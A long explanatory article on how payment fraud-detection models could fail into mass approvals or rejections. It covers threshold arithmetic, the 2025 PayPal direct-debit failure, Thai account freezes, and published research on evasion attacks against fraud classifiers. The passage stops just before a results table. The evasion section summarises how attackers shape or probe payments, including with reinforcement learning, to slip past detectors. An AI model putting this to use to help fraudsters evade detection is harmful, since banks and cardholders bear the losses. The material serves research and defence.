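# How AI fraud-detection systems could be manipulated into mass approvals or rejections of payments

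## How an AI system decides whether a payment goes through

Payment fraud detection means distinguishing payments that serve the account holder's own purposes from those that serve a thief or scammer. Banks, card networks and payment firms now use machine-learning models for much of this work. These programs learn from past payments which combinations of amount, place, device and habit tend to go with fraud. The model has to assess each payment while the customer waits, usually within a fraction of a second, and the same model is used for very large numbers of customers.

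Someone who can change how a whole fraud-detection system treats payments could do far more damage than a thief with one stolen card, who can take only what that card gives access to. An accidental fault in the system could also do far more damage than the thief. The system might approve large numbers of fraudulent payments (a mass approval) or reject large numbers of honest customers (a mass rejection). How that could happen depends on the system's components and on when it acts during a payment.

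### From request to settlement

When a customer buys shoes online for €100 with a debit card, the shop's payment processor sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks that the card is valid and that the account holds enough money. It also computes a fraud score, an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The bank then approves or declines the payment. An approval is called an authorisation. If the payment is authorised, the customer sees "approved" a second or two later. At that point, the bank has set €100 aside but has not yet transferred it.

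Clearing follows, usually within a day or so. The shop submits its completed sales, and the network works out what each bank owes the others. The banks pay those sums in settlement, often another day or more later. The payment is therefore scored for fraud near the start, before the money moves. Shops, processors and networks often run their own fraud models, so a single purchase may be scored several times before it reaches the issuing bank.

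How much a wrong approval costs depends on what the bank can still undo, which varies greatly by payment type. Card payments are fairly easy to reverse. The shop can cancel a sale before clearing, and even after settlement the cardholder can dispute it. The issuing bank then starts a chargeback, a procedure under the network's rules that takes the money back from the shop's side. For many kinds of dispute, the time limit is around four months.

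With a direct debit, the payee collects the money, typically on a date the payer knows in advance, so the payer has days to cancel. Under the main euro scheme for consumers, the payer can also claim a refund within eight weeks of the debit without giving a reason, or within thirteen months if there was never a valid mandate.

An instant transfer leaves almost no such room. Euro instant payments must reach the payee within ten seconds, after which the sending bank can ask for the money back but cannot take it. The best time to stop a payment is therefore before it leaves. Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks hold a transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. UK banks must also reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks customers into sending the money themselves. They must pay up to £85,000, whether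 or not anyone recovers the money from the criminal. Head Topics' *UK Finance Fraud Losses Surge 25% Amid Tech Sector Accountability Demands* (2026), citing figures from the British banking trade body, reports that victims of this fraud got back £205.7 million in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of what they had lost.

Many banks also check payments again after they go through. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) distinguishes real-time detection, which can block a payment, from "posterior" detection, which raises alerts on completed payments and leaves investigators to block the card. Investigators take from a few minutes to several days to verify an alert, which is often soon enough to prevent the next fraud on a card but too late to stop an instant transfer.

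### Features, model and rules

The model receives each payment as a row of numbers called features. Some describe the payment itself, such as the amount, the hour, the type of shop, and whether the customer has used this device before. Others summarise the account's history, such as the number of payments in the past hour or the ratio of this amount to the customer's usual one. A €100 order for shoes looks ordinary if it comes at seven in the evening from a familiar phone, but unusual if it comes at four in the morning from a new device and is the fifth purchase in ten minutes.

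Published descriptions differ on how much history the split-second decision uses. *The Importance of Future Information* describes real-time checks as simple rules and models that use only raw information about the transaction, leaving the richer history for the later check. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) write that fraud detection usually works on aggregated features, which combine many past payments into a picture of the customer's behaviour. One of them works at Worldline, a large payment processor. Practice probably varies with how quickly a firm can look up an account's past. The difference matters for security because a fraudster can control the amount of a payment much more easily than the account's last six months of payments.

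The model computes the score from the features. *ARMS* (2020), which presents a system for managing fraud rules, describes the standard score as a number between 0 and 1, typically the probability of fraud given the features. The most common type of model in UK finance in 2024 was gradient boosting, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It accounted for 32% of all AI uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

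*ARMS* describes a design in which a layer of rules, rather than the score alone, decides what happens to a payment. The rules take the score and the features and return accept, alert or decline. One rule might accept every payment with a score below 0.5, while another declines every payment above an amount considered risky. A large payment with a low score triggers both, so each rule has a priority that determines which one applies. Staff can switch rules on and off at any time.

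The threshold, the score above which the bank declines or holds a payment, is set outside the model. A bank can therefore change the outcome of thousands of payments by editing one number, without changing the model. The model is only one part of the decision system that can go wrong. The other parts are the data feeds, rules, thresholds, human reviewers and the software that carries out the decision.

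Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* describes how the industry began with fixed checklists of rules, then added predictive models, and later graph analytics, which map links between people and accounts. The industry is now adding generative AI to these tools without replacing them.

### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold catches more fraud but also rejects more legitimate payments. Banks usually balance the two by assigning a cost to each kind of mistake. Let L be the bank's loss when it approves a fraudulent payment, and let c be the cost of a false decline, which is a legitimate payment that the bank rejects as suspected fraud. The cost c includes the lost fee, the customer's phone call to the bank, and the chance that the customer switches to another bank's card. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, and let p be the probability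 that a given payment is fraudulent.

- Approving costs L with probability p, so the expected cost is p × L.
- Declining costs c with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c.

Declining is the cheaper choice when p × L > (1 − p) × c. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (L + c) > c, and so the bank should decline when

p > c / (c + L).

If a missed fraud costs the bank L = €100 and refusing an honest payment costs it c = €5, the threshold is a fraud probability of 5/105, or about 4.8%. The bank should therefore refuse even a payment that is 95% likely to be honest, because missing a fraud costs twenty times as much as refusing an honest payment.

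The threshold depends on the payment amount. If c stays at €5, the threshold is 33% for a €10 payment and 0.5% for a €1,000 payment. It also depends on the payment type, since L is what the bank loses after any recovery. If chargebacks return €60 of every €100 of card fraud to the issuing bank, L falls to €40 and the threshold rises to about 11%. For an instant transfer that nobody can recall, L stays near the full amount, so the threshold should be lower.

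The formula assumes that the score is the true probability of fraud. If the model gives a score of 4.8% to payments of which 15% are fraudulent, the bank will get the wrong answer even if it applies the formula correctly. The formula also evaluates each payment separately, as though errors were independent.

The same arithmetic explains why people review so few cases. Suppose a reviewer is always right and costs r per case, and the customer doesn't mind waiting. Review is then worthwhile only if r is below both p × L and (1 − p) × c. For a €100 payment, review is most valuable at the threshold, where both quantities equal €4.76, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile. With c fixed at €5, a review that costs more than €5 is never worthwhile, however large the payment. In practice c varies. Wrongly stopping the deposit on a house does far more than €5 of damage, so a phone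 call to check it is worth the cost.

### Reviewers and late labels

*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes how a retail bank handles doubtful cases. The system sends an alert to the customer. If the customer does not respond, the alert goes to a specialist, who may contact the account owner. When the specialists run out of time, the bank drops the remaining alerts or puts them in a backlog. The capacity for human review is therefore fixed, even when alerts rise suddenly. *FAA Framework* (2025) proposes easing the shortage of reviewers with large language models that gather evidence and help resolve alerts.

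The results of reviewers' investigations also return to the system as new rules or retraining data, according to *FAA Framework*. To retrain the model, the bank needs each past payment labeled "fraud" or "legitimate". Investigators supply some labels quickly. Most others depend on customers, who may notice a strange charge only when they read a monthly statement, and who then report it or start a dispute that ends in a chargeback. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports that reliable fraud labels take weeks to months to arrive and remain incomplete because investigators can cover only some of the cases. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some cardholders rarely check their statements, so frauds they miss stay in the training data labeled as legitimate.

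Waiting for complete labels doesn't work, because customers' habits and fraudsters' methods change in the meantime. One compromise is to train two models. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines a "feedback" classifier, which learns from the alerts that investigators have just checked, with a "delayed" classifier. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each contributes to the final score. The feedback classifier keeps up with new tactics, but its training sample is small and unrepresentative because it includes only payments that already looked suspicious.

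Banks also often don't learn that they have wrongly declined a purchase, because the customer pays with another card. They do find out about approved frauds sooner or later, when the customer complains and may seek a chargeback. Banks can partly correct the bias towards suspicious cases by reviewing other transactions too. According to *FAA Framework*, real alert systems routinely send some random transactions to manual review, whatever their score.

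### How widely firms use such systems

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 33% of the 118 responding firms already used AI for fraud detection and a further 31% expected to within three years. *Financial Stability in Focus* (Bank of England, 2025) gives the combined figure of 64%. Only the optimisation of internal processes had a higher figure, at 72%. The respondents included insurers and asset managers as well as banks, so the 64% does not measure how many payment firms score payments with a model. That share may well be higher.

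The two authorities published a new survey on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of its 196 respondents used AI for some purpose, compared with 75% in 2024, although the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material.

Firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous in 2024. This is little reassurance about payments, because the figure covers AI of every kind, and a fraud system with a human team behind it could reasonably count as "semi-autonomous" even though no person sees the great majority of its decisions. Fraud models, which firms have long allowed to block payments, are also different from the newer AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Fewer than 10% of respondents to the 2026 survey expected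 to let agents do things such as initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

### An example bank

Consider an imaginary bank that handles 10 million payments a day, averaging €100, so that €1 billion passes through its decision system daily. Of these payments 0.1% are fraudulent. The system catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly declines 0.2% of the legitimate payments. An ordinary day then looks like this:

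| | Declined | Approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 19,980 | 9,970,020 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 27,980 | 9,972,020 | 10,000,000 |

The figures are round assumptions, but the 80% is plausible. According to the UK trade body, banks prevented more than £810 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, while £343.5 million was lost, a catch rate of about 70%. That rate is measured by value, whereas the example counts payments, and it depends on the industry's own estimate of what it prevented.

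Even on a good day, only 8,000 of the 27,980 payments this bank declines, or 29%, are fraudulent, so most of the people it turns away are honest. The 29% is higher than the bank's 4.8% threshold because it is the average fraud probability across all declined payments, while the threshold is the lowest probability at which the bank declines a payment.

The system is still well worth having. If each fraud costs the bank €100, the value of an average payment, missed frauds cost €200,000 a day. False declines, at €5 each, cost another €99,900. Approving everything would cost €1 million. If payments are spread evenly over the day, the bank decides on about 6,900 a minute, worth about €690,000. Each minute, it misses one or two frauds and wrongly declines about fourteen legitimate payments.

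## What counts as a mass approval or a mass rejection

On an ordinary day the example bank approves 2,000 fraudulent payments and declines 19,980 legitimate ones. These mistakes have no common cause except that fraud is hard to recognise, and the bank accepted them when it chose its threshold.

A mass approval is a single failure of a decision system that lets through many payments the system should have stopped. A mass rejection is a single failure that stops many legitimate payments. In both cases, the errors are in addition to the system's ordinary ones and share a cause, so they stop when someone repairs that cause. For example, if engineers fix a broken data feed at three o'clock and the decline rate is back to normal a minute later, the extra declines before three were a mass rejection.

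No fixed number of errors counts as "many". An extra 5,000 false declines in a day would be a disaster for a small bank, but would raise the example bank's usual count by only a quarter. It is more useful to compare the errors with the usual number for the same hour and kind of payment. If a bank wrongly declines fourteen payments in a typical minute and then 1,400 in the next, the increase needs an explanation.

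The failure can be in any part of the decision system. Criminals who take over a payment switch, the computer that routes authorisation requests, can forge approvals without involving the model.

### Events that look similar

Suppose thieves break into a retailer's database, and fraudulent payments at the example bank double to 20,000 a day. The bank still catches 80% of them, so 4,000 get through and losses double to €400,000. This is a wave of separate frauds, and nothing in the decision system has failed. Now suppose fraud attempts stay at 10,000 a day, but a fault lowers the catch rate to 60%. Again 4,000 frauds get through and the bank loses €400,000, but this time it has suffered a mass approval. The bank can't tell the two cases apart from its losses alone. It also needs its catch rate, which it can't work out until it has fraud labels.

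A fraudster who shapes a payment so that the model scores it as legitimate, known as an evasion, causes one wrong decision. If the same trick works thousands of times, the resulting approvals count as a mass approval because the same weakness in the model caused them all.

When a card network goes down, honest and fraudulent payments both stop without anyone deciding on them, so the outage doesn't count as a mass rejection, though customers may not notice the difference. When only the fraud model goes down, payments keep arriving without scores, and the bank's software must still handle them. If it approves them all, that counts as a mass approval, and if it declines them all, a mass rejection, because the software that handles unscored payments is part of the decision system.

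A badly chosen policy can do as much damage as a failure, but it does not count as a mass rejection. If managers at the example bank are worried about a new scam and deliberately cut the threshold for a €100 payment from 4.8% to 0.48%, the system is doing what its owners decided, even though the bank will turn away far more honest customers. If an employee types 0.48 instead of 4.8 by mistake, the same customers are refused, and this is a mass rejection because the bank did not intend it. Investigators therefore need the record of who changed what, and why, as well as the list of declined payments. Intent also affects the remedy. Restoring the old setting is enough after a typing error, but managers who chose a bad policy will reinstate it unless someone persuades them it is wrong.

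### What each failure costs

Mass approvals and mass rejections have very different costs. The table compares an ordinary day at the example bank with a day when the system approves everything and a day when false declines rise from 0.2% to 20% of legitimate payments. It uses the earlier assumptions, including a cost of €5 per false decline. On the mass-rejection day, the bank still catches 80% of fraud.

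| | Ordinary day | Everything approved | 20% false declines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frauds approved | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraud losses | €200,000 | €1,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Legitimate payments declined | 19,980 | 0 | 1,998,000 |
| Value of those payments | €1,998,000 | €0 | €199,800,000 |
| Cost to the bank of false declines | €99,900 | €0 | €9,990,000 |
| Total cost to the bank | €299,900 | €1,000,000 | €10,190,000 |

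Switching off fraud detection for a whole day raises fraud losses from €0.2 million to €1 million. That increase is unwelcome but manageable for a bank that handles €1 billion a day, and the bank also avoids the cost of false declines. Over half an hour, the additional fraud comes to less than €17,000. The losses are small because only one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and the failure does not by itself increase the number of fraud attempts.

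A large loss therefore requires criminals who know about the failure, or discover it by chance, and are ready to submit many more payments than usual while it lasts. They also need a stock of stolen cards or hijacked accounts, and somewhere to send the money before the bank can get it back.

A mass rejection doesn't require an attacker to submit payments or cash out the proceeds, because it blocks payments that honest customers are already making. A false-decline rate of 20% would stop about 2 million legitimate payments worth €200 million in a day. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption, or to extort money by threatening it, therefore has much less to arrange. For the same reason, an accidental fault has its full effect from the first minute.

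Customers still have the €200 million, and many will pay with another card or try again the next day, so it is not a loss in the way stolen money is. If one stopped purchase in ten never happens, shops lose €20 million in sales, only part of which would have been profit. The €5 per false decline is a plausible cost when a bank refuses one customer, who can use another card, but it is probably too low here. When a bank refuses a fifth of all payments, its phone lines jam, a second card from the same bank may not work either, and some of the stopped payments are rent or wages.

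People also notice a mass rejection sooner than a mass approval. The bank will hear about a rejection within hours. A mass approval improves the service at first, since customers whom the system would have wrongly declined now get through. The earliest sign of one at the example bank would be that declines had fallen to zero from the normal rate of about nineteen a minute.

### A formula for the loss

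For a mass approval, a simple product gives the size of the loss:

loss = payments per minute × average value × minutes until stopped × share not recovered

"Payments" here means the fraudulent payments that get through because of the failure. Suppose criminals send 1,000 a minute, averaging €500, the bank stops them after 30 minutes, and it recovers a fifth of the money. The loss is

1,000 × €500 × 30 × 0.8 = €12 million.

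The example bank normally receives about seven fraudulent payments a minute, so this attack would multiply fraud attempts by more than 140. It would still be easy to overlook in a count of all payments, which would rise by only about 14%, from 6,900 a minute to 7,900. It would be much easier to notice in the total value, which would rise by 72%, from about €690,000 a minute to €1.19 million.

The criminals largely determine the number and value of the payments, within the limits on the accounts they use. The time depends on how quickly the bank notices the failure and whether anyone on duty is authorized to stop payments. The payment type largely determines the share not recovered. If the same €15 million left as instant transfers and none came back, the bank would lose all of it. If it were spent on card purchases and the bank recovered 60% through chargebacks, the bank would lose €6 million,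 but the shops would bear much of the other €9 million, so the formula gives different results for the bank and for the payment system as a whole.

The formula multiplies its factors, so a bank that caps any one of them lowers the highest possible loss in the same proportion. The formula also simplifies by assuming a constant rate of payments. A real attack would probably start with a few trial payments, speed up once they succeeded and slow down as the criminals ran out of usable accounts. The number of payments per minute is therefore best read as an average over the whole failure.

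### The PayPal failure of August 2025

PayPal has more than 30 million customers in Germany and often collects the money for their purchases from their bank accounts by direct debit. It is supposed to filter out fraudulent debits before submitting the rest to the banks.

Late one week in August 2025, according to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, that filter failed "completely or for the most part", and PayPal passed on direct debits without checking them. heise online's *Paypal* reports that several banks' security systems detected irregularities, and that those banks blocked all PayPal payments the following Monday, including legitimate ones. The banks included Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank and DZ Bank, which processes payments for Germany's cooperative banks. Shops did not receive their money, and staff had to process some of the resulting backlog by hand.

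The sources disagree on when the filter failed. BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'* puts the failure on the Monday. KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), a consultancy paper that describes the incident without naming PayPal, says the filters were off from Friday evening to Monday morning. The earlier start is more likely, because TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* quotes a PayPal help page that described an interruption "over the weekend". KPMG calls this period "several hours", but it is about sixty hours long.

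PayPal acknowledged only a "temporary service interruption" affecting certain transactions of its partner banks, and told heise online that the problem was technical and unrelated to security. Its help page mentioned a "small number of accounts". According to heise online's *Paypal disruptions*, PayPal later blamed programming errors and said that the incident had affected less than 5% of its German customers. That could be up to 1.5 million people, each of whom was to receive a €10 credit.

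In a statement to the news agency dpa, reproduced in stol.it's *Panne bei PayPal*, the German savings banks' association confirmed unauthorised direct debits from PayPal against various banks. It said these had considerable effects on payments across Europe, especially in Germany. Savings-bank customers had noticed the problem for some hours on Monday, it added, and payments had been running normally since Tuesday morning. But a PayPal transaction that heise online tried through one savings bank on Tuesday evening failed.

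The total is disputed. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that banks had blocked more than €10 billion, without specifying its sources. An anonymous banking source told Reuters that the figure was between hundreds of millions and billions of euros, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. PayPal neither confirmed nor denied the higher figure. KPMG states the higher figure as fact, but as the value of the unchecked debits that reached German banks, which may differ from the value the banks blocked.

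PayPal's payment volume gives some reason to doubt that €10 billion of ordinary purchases were involved. PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports a worldwide volume of just over $458 billion for the quarter, or about $5 billion a day. Ten billion euros was then $11.7 billion, more than two days of that volume, and German direct debits are only a part of it. KPMG may have the explanation, since it writes that some individual debits ran to several hundred million euros. Thirty debits of €300 million would account for €9 billion, and they would look much more like software errors than thefts, since hardly any private account could pay them. But KPMG gives no source for this claim, so the total remains uncertain.

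PayPal lost far less than any of these totals. Its chief financial officer, Jamie Miller, told investors that the disruption had taken 1.5 percentage points off the quarter's growth in transaction margin, which is roughly what PayPal keeps from payments after the direct costs of handling them. Most of this was money set aside for expected losses on transactions. PayPal expected a transaction margin of about $15.5 billion for the whole year, so 1.5 points for one quarter should be around $50–60 million. That is about 0.5% of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s total.

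If the reports about the filter are right, the PayPal incident was a mass approval, because one fault kept letting through debits that the filter should have stopped, until someone dealt with it. The modest loss fits the arithmetic of the example bank, in which a detector that approves everything costs relatively little unless criminals are ready to exploit it. The banks' intervention and the ease of reversing direct debits presumably kept the loss down too. KPMG describes, only as a conceivable scenario, how criminals might have noticed that a test payment had gone through and then submitted debits in bulk from fake and hijacked accounts.

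The banks' response is harder to classify. For shops it was a mass rejection triggered by one fault at PayPal, but it was arguably also a deliberate and defensible policy, since the banks couldn't quickly separate good debits from bad. Accounts differ on whether the banks' software imposed the block automatically or staff ordered it after seeing the alerts. KPMG argues that the banks had no more precise option, because their monitoring checked individual accounts for unusual behaviour and lacked adequate checks for a sudden jump in volume from one large submitter or for absurd amounts among consumer debits. The alerts also mostly went unreviewed at weekends. KPMG sells reviews of fraud controls, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but its criticism fits the sequence of events.

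The block caused much of the visible disruption. PayPal treated the refused debits as a sign of insufficient funds, and announced that it would retry them and charge a fee. heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect* reports that the retailer Otto suspended PayPal payments, and that Hessische Landesbank was checking individual payments by hand to avoid booking them twice. PayPal accounts for almost 30% of German online retail sales, according to a trade research institute cited in the article. The financial supervisor in Luxembourg, where PayPal has its European base, saw no major disruption that required it to intervene, but KPMG counts the incident among the largest operational failures in European payments in recent years.

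All these reports describe a fault, not an attack, and none establishes that the part of the filter that failed was a machine-learning model. KPMG names the checks on batches of payments and on mandates (customers' permissions for direct debits), and either could be a set of fixed rules.

### Thailand's account freezes

In September 2025, Thai shopkeepers and street vendors began finding that they could not use the money in their bank accounts. The police and banks were pursuing mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. According to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday to ease account freeze* (2025), they had begun to trace the stolen money further, so they suspended more accounts. A vendor's account could be suspended because a customer had paid for lunch with the proceeds of a scam.

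The authorities did this on purpose. Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, said victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it. By then the criminals have moved the money and spent some of it, so, she said, "we have to cast a wide net" (Khaosod English, *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong*, 2025).

Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Officials said this was not a significant increase and that banks were holding only the suspicious amount, for at most seven days, not freezing whole accounts. But The Phuket News reports that the amount to be frozen sometimes exceeded the balance, which would have left the account holder with nothing to spend.

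It is unclear how many of the account holders were innocent. Officials reviewed more than 100 cases from 14 September and released only 11, because most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail. But such a link does not show wrongdoing. It was the reason for the suspensions, and an honest shop that has sold something to a criminal has one too.

The effects spread well beyond the suspended accounts. Khaosod English describes long queues at cash machines and photographs of shops with signs refusing bank transfers. Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank attributed that month's abnormal withdrawals to fear of the freezes and said payment habits were back to normal by October. A measure that reached roughly 10,000 accounts in a week therefore changed how a much larger number of people paid, at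 least for a few weeks. The cost of €5 per false decline leaves out this kind of loss because it counts only the customers whom the bank turns away.

The freezes do not meet the definition of a mass rejection. They came from a policy that officials chose and defended, and they held money already in accounts instead of declining payments at authorisation. Officials explained them by citing money trails and police orders, not a fraud model's scores. Some banks did have a technical fault in the same month. They failed to update their end-of-day transactions on 1 September and showed customers outdated balances, but they corrected the fault the next day.

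The freezes were a policy, so the remedy was to change the rules. The Bank of Thailand promised to release innocent people's money within hours instead of days, and to suspend only accounts directly connected to a fraud case. Further measures were due to take effect in August 2026, and officials again warned that these might affect innocent people, according to Thairath (2026).

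## Evasion: payments shaped to look legitimate

A thief with a stolen card can sometimes get past a fraud model without tampering with it. If banks tend to decline a €900 order from a new device at four in the morning, he can spend €90 in the early evening instead. Fraudsters have long evaded detection this way by guesswork. Researchers have now built programs that generate such guesses systematically, and have measured how often the programs succeed.

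### A search for a profitable payment

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, treat evasion as a search with a budget. The attacker starts with a payment that the model would stop and alters its features until the model lets it through. Every alteration costs him something, so he goes ahead only if

gain from the payment − cost of the changes ≥ the profit he requires.

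Most earlier research concerned images and looked for changes too small for a person to notice. That aim makes little sense for payments, which people rarely look at. In one example from Kireev and colleagues, a fraudster starts with a $200 payment from an Android phone. Switching to an iPhone has a price, but nobody can say whether it is a "small" change. If he can get $2,000 through instead of $200, he won't mind that the new payment looks nothing like the old one.

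Larger payments bring in more money but are harder to get through. At the example bank, the threshold is 4.8% for a €100 payment and only 0.5% for a €1,000 payment. Suppose a stolen card costs the thief €20, and he expects a €100 payment to succeed 60% of the time and a €1,000 payment 5% of the time. His expected profit is 0.6 × €100 − €20 = €40 on the small payment and 0.05 × €1,000 − €20 = €30 on the large one. The small payment is the better choice, but he will need a lot of cards to make much money.

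A bank can therefore aim to make evasion unprofitable even if it can't make it impossible. To do this, it only needs a figure that the attacker's costs are unlikely to fall below.

### What the attacker controls, knows and cannot see

The attacker can choose a payment's amount, its timing and usually the shop. He knows some other features, such as the card's brand, but can't change them. The rest are hidden from him, and most of these summarise the account's history. Someone who buys a stolen card number doesn't know whether its owner usually spends €30 or €300, or how many payments the owner has made today. Each fraud changes the history a little by adding one to the count of recent payments, but the attacker can't control the totals without knowing what they were before.

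Some laboratory attacks ignore these limits. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a simple model on a public set of European card payments from 2013. It caught 92% of the frauds, but only 56% after the researchers used full access to the model to alter them. In the altered fraud they print in full, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moves by 2.2 seconds. Any thief could make those two changes, but the attack also shifts 28 anonymised features by about 2.2 each. These features are mathematical mixtures of fields that the data's publishers kept confidential, so outsiders can't tell what purchase, if any, would produce the new values.

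The same difficulty arises with ordinary features. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) points out that a program that alters the model's inputs directly may return averages and counts that contradict each other, so no real payment could produce them.

An attacker may also need to know the model's decision threshold. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) tested three standard attack programs on a model that screened German loan applications. The programs assumed a threshold of 0.5, but the real one was 0.192, so they stopped searching too early and every attack failed. Once the programs used the right threshold, every attack succeeded. A bank therefore has some reason to keep its thresholds secret, although an attacker can learn about them from which payments go through.

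### Early tests on bank data and a live system

Carminati and colleagues used two sets of real transfers from a large banking group, about a million payments in total. The bank had removed the known frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones modelled on typical attacks. Their attacker trains his own fraud detector on old bank data. He uses it to adjust the amount and timing of each fraud, and submits only the frauds it would pass.

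The attacker needs a set of bank data for training, which is hard to get, and about a month of each victim's payments to work out the hidden features. The researchers suggest that he could get the payment history with malware on the victim's device.

In the paper's headline result, 60% to 100% of the submitted frauds evaded detection, depending on the detector, though a few of the detailed results are as low as 45%. The highest rates are less meaningful because they come largely from a weak detector, a logistic regression that caught only 46% of ordinary frauds. The result for the random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, is more informative because it caught 96% of ordinary frauds. About 60% of the shaped frauds still got past it, even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

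The attacker's results look worse if we count accounts instead of payments. He planned between five and twenty frauds on each account, and the random forest caught at least one on 66% to 95% of the accounts unless he had full knowledge of it. With full knowledge of a detector, he was never caught, because he tested each fraud on an exact copy and dropped those it flagged. This left him with only about a third of his planned frauds against the random forest. Carminati and colleagues considered the method impractical for most criminals because it was too risky and the data it needed was too hard to get.

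Tests on live systems are rare. Cartella and colleagues, who worked at Sony, used their own model to prepare 44 altered frauds and submitted them to an unnamed system then in production. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. The result shows that evasion can work outside the laboratory, but the researchers don't report what the system was used to decide or how well it performed.

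### An attack that learns from each decline

Putting malware on every victim's device is much harder than buying stolen card numbers, so *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with less information. He knows roughly how fraud systems work and what kinds of features they use, but he doesn't know the trained model or the accounts' histories. He has no payment data to practise on and learns only whether each payment goes through.

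A card thief who learns this way risks losing cards, because every test is an attempted fraud and the bank may block the card if it declines the payment. Someone attacking an image classifier, by contrast, can often try thousands of pictures before using the best one. The thief has to decide how many cards to use on new kinds of payment and how many on repeating what has already worked.

FRAUD-RLA makes this choice with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. For each card, the program takes the features the attacker knows and proposes values for those he controls. It earns a reward of one if the payment passes and zero if the bank declines it. The hidden features change with every attempt, so the program has to find payments that pass regardless of the account's history.

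The researchers used three sources of data: a simulator of customers and payment terminals, the set of card payments from 2013 that Fok and colleagues also used, and a group of artificial classification problems unrelated to payments. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each, and added a rule that rejected payments with extreme values. For comparison, they tested a "copying" attacker, who has seen genuine payments and imitates them without learning from the results.

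The table gives the share of frauds that got through. In the simulated payments, the attacker can't see any of the features that summarise the history of the customer or the terminal. The features of the 2013 payments have no clear meaning, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker controls, knows or can't see. In the rows shown, the attacker controls a quarter of them, knows another quarter and can't see the remaining half.

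| Data and detector | Ordinary frauds missed by the model | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Copying attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated, random forest | 18% | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | 19% | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| 2013 cards, random forest | 9% | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| 2013 cards, neural network | 10% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

On the simulated payments, the random forest and the neural network miss almost the same share of ordinary frauds, so a bank that compared them on past data would have no reason to prefer either. Against an attacker who learns, one misses 28% and the other 97%. The gap is even wider on the easiest of the artificial problems, where the random forest misses about 3% of the attacks and the neural network about 96%.

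Hiding the histories from the attacker helped protect the random forest but not the neural network. When the attacker controlled every feature of the simulated payments, 75% of his first 4,000 frauds got past the random forest, compared with 28% when the histories were hidden. For the neural network, the figures were 89% and 97%.

Lunghi and colleagues say their program is no immediate threat to any real system. They left out limits on how often a card can be used, the delay when a person reviews a payment, and categories such as the type of shop. These omissions make the attack look easier than it would be in practice.

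In at least one respect, though, the test understates how well the attacks would work. The researchers balanced their data so that half the payments were fraudulent. The published precision and recall imply that the random forest rejected about 4% of the legitimate simulated payments. The example bank wrongly declines 0.2%, and at 4% it would turn away some 400,000 legitimate payments a day. A real bank would have to set a more lenient threshold, which would let more of the attacks through.

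### How the rules of the test change the result

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such results depend on what the simulated attacker is allowed to change. It uses four public datasets: the 2013 card payments, the IEEE-CIS online payments, the Sparkov simulated card payments, and loans from the American platform Lending Club. The model for the Lending Club data predicts which borrowers will default rather than which payments are fraudulent.

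In the main experiment, the attacking program had full access to a neural network and could change each input only slightly, by up to a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features. The researchers applied three protocols, or sets of rules:

- With no constraints, the program could produce impossible records, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.
- With filtering, the researchers ran the same attack and then threw away the impossible records.
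- With constraints built in, the program repaired the record after every step. For a loan, it recalculated the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. In a stricter version, it also left alone every field that a real attacker couldn't change, such as credit-bureau records.

The next table shows how many of the model's decisions changed while the record remained valid. The figures are averages over three runs.

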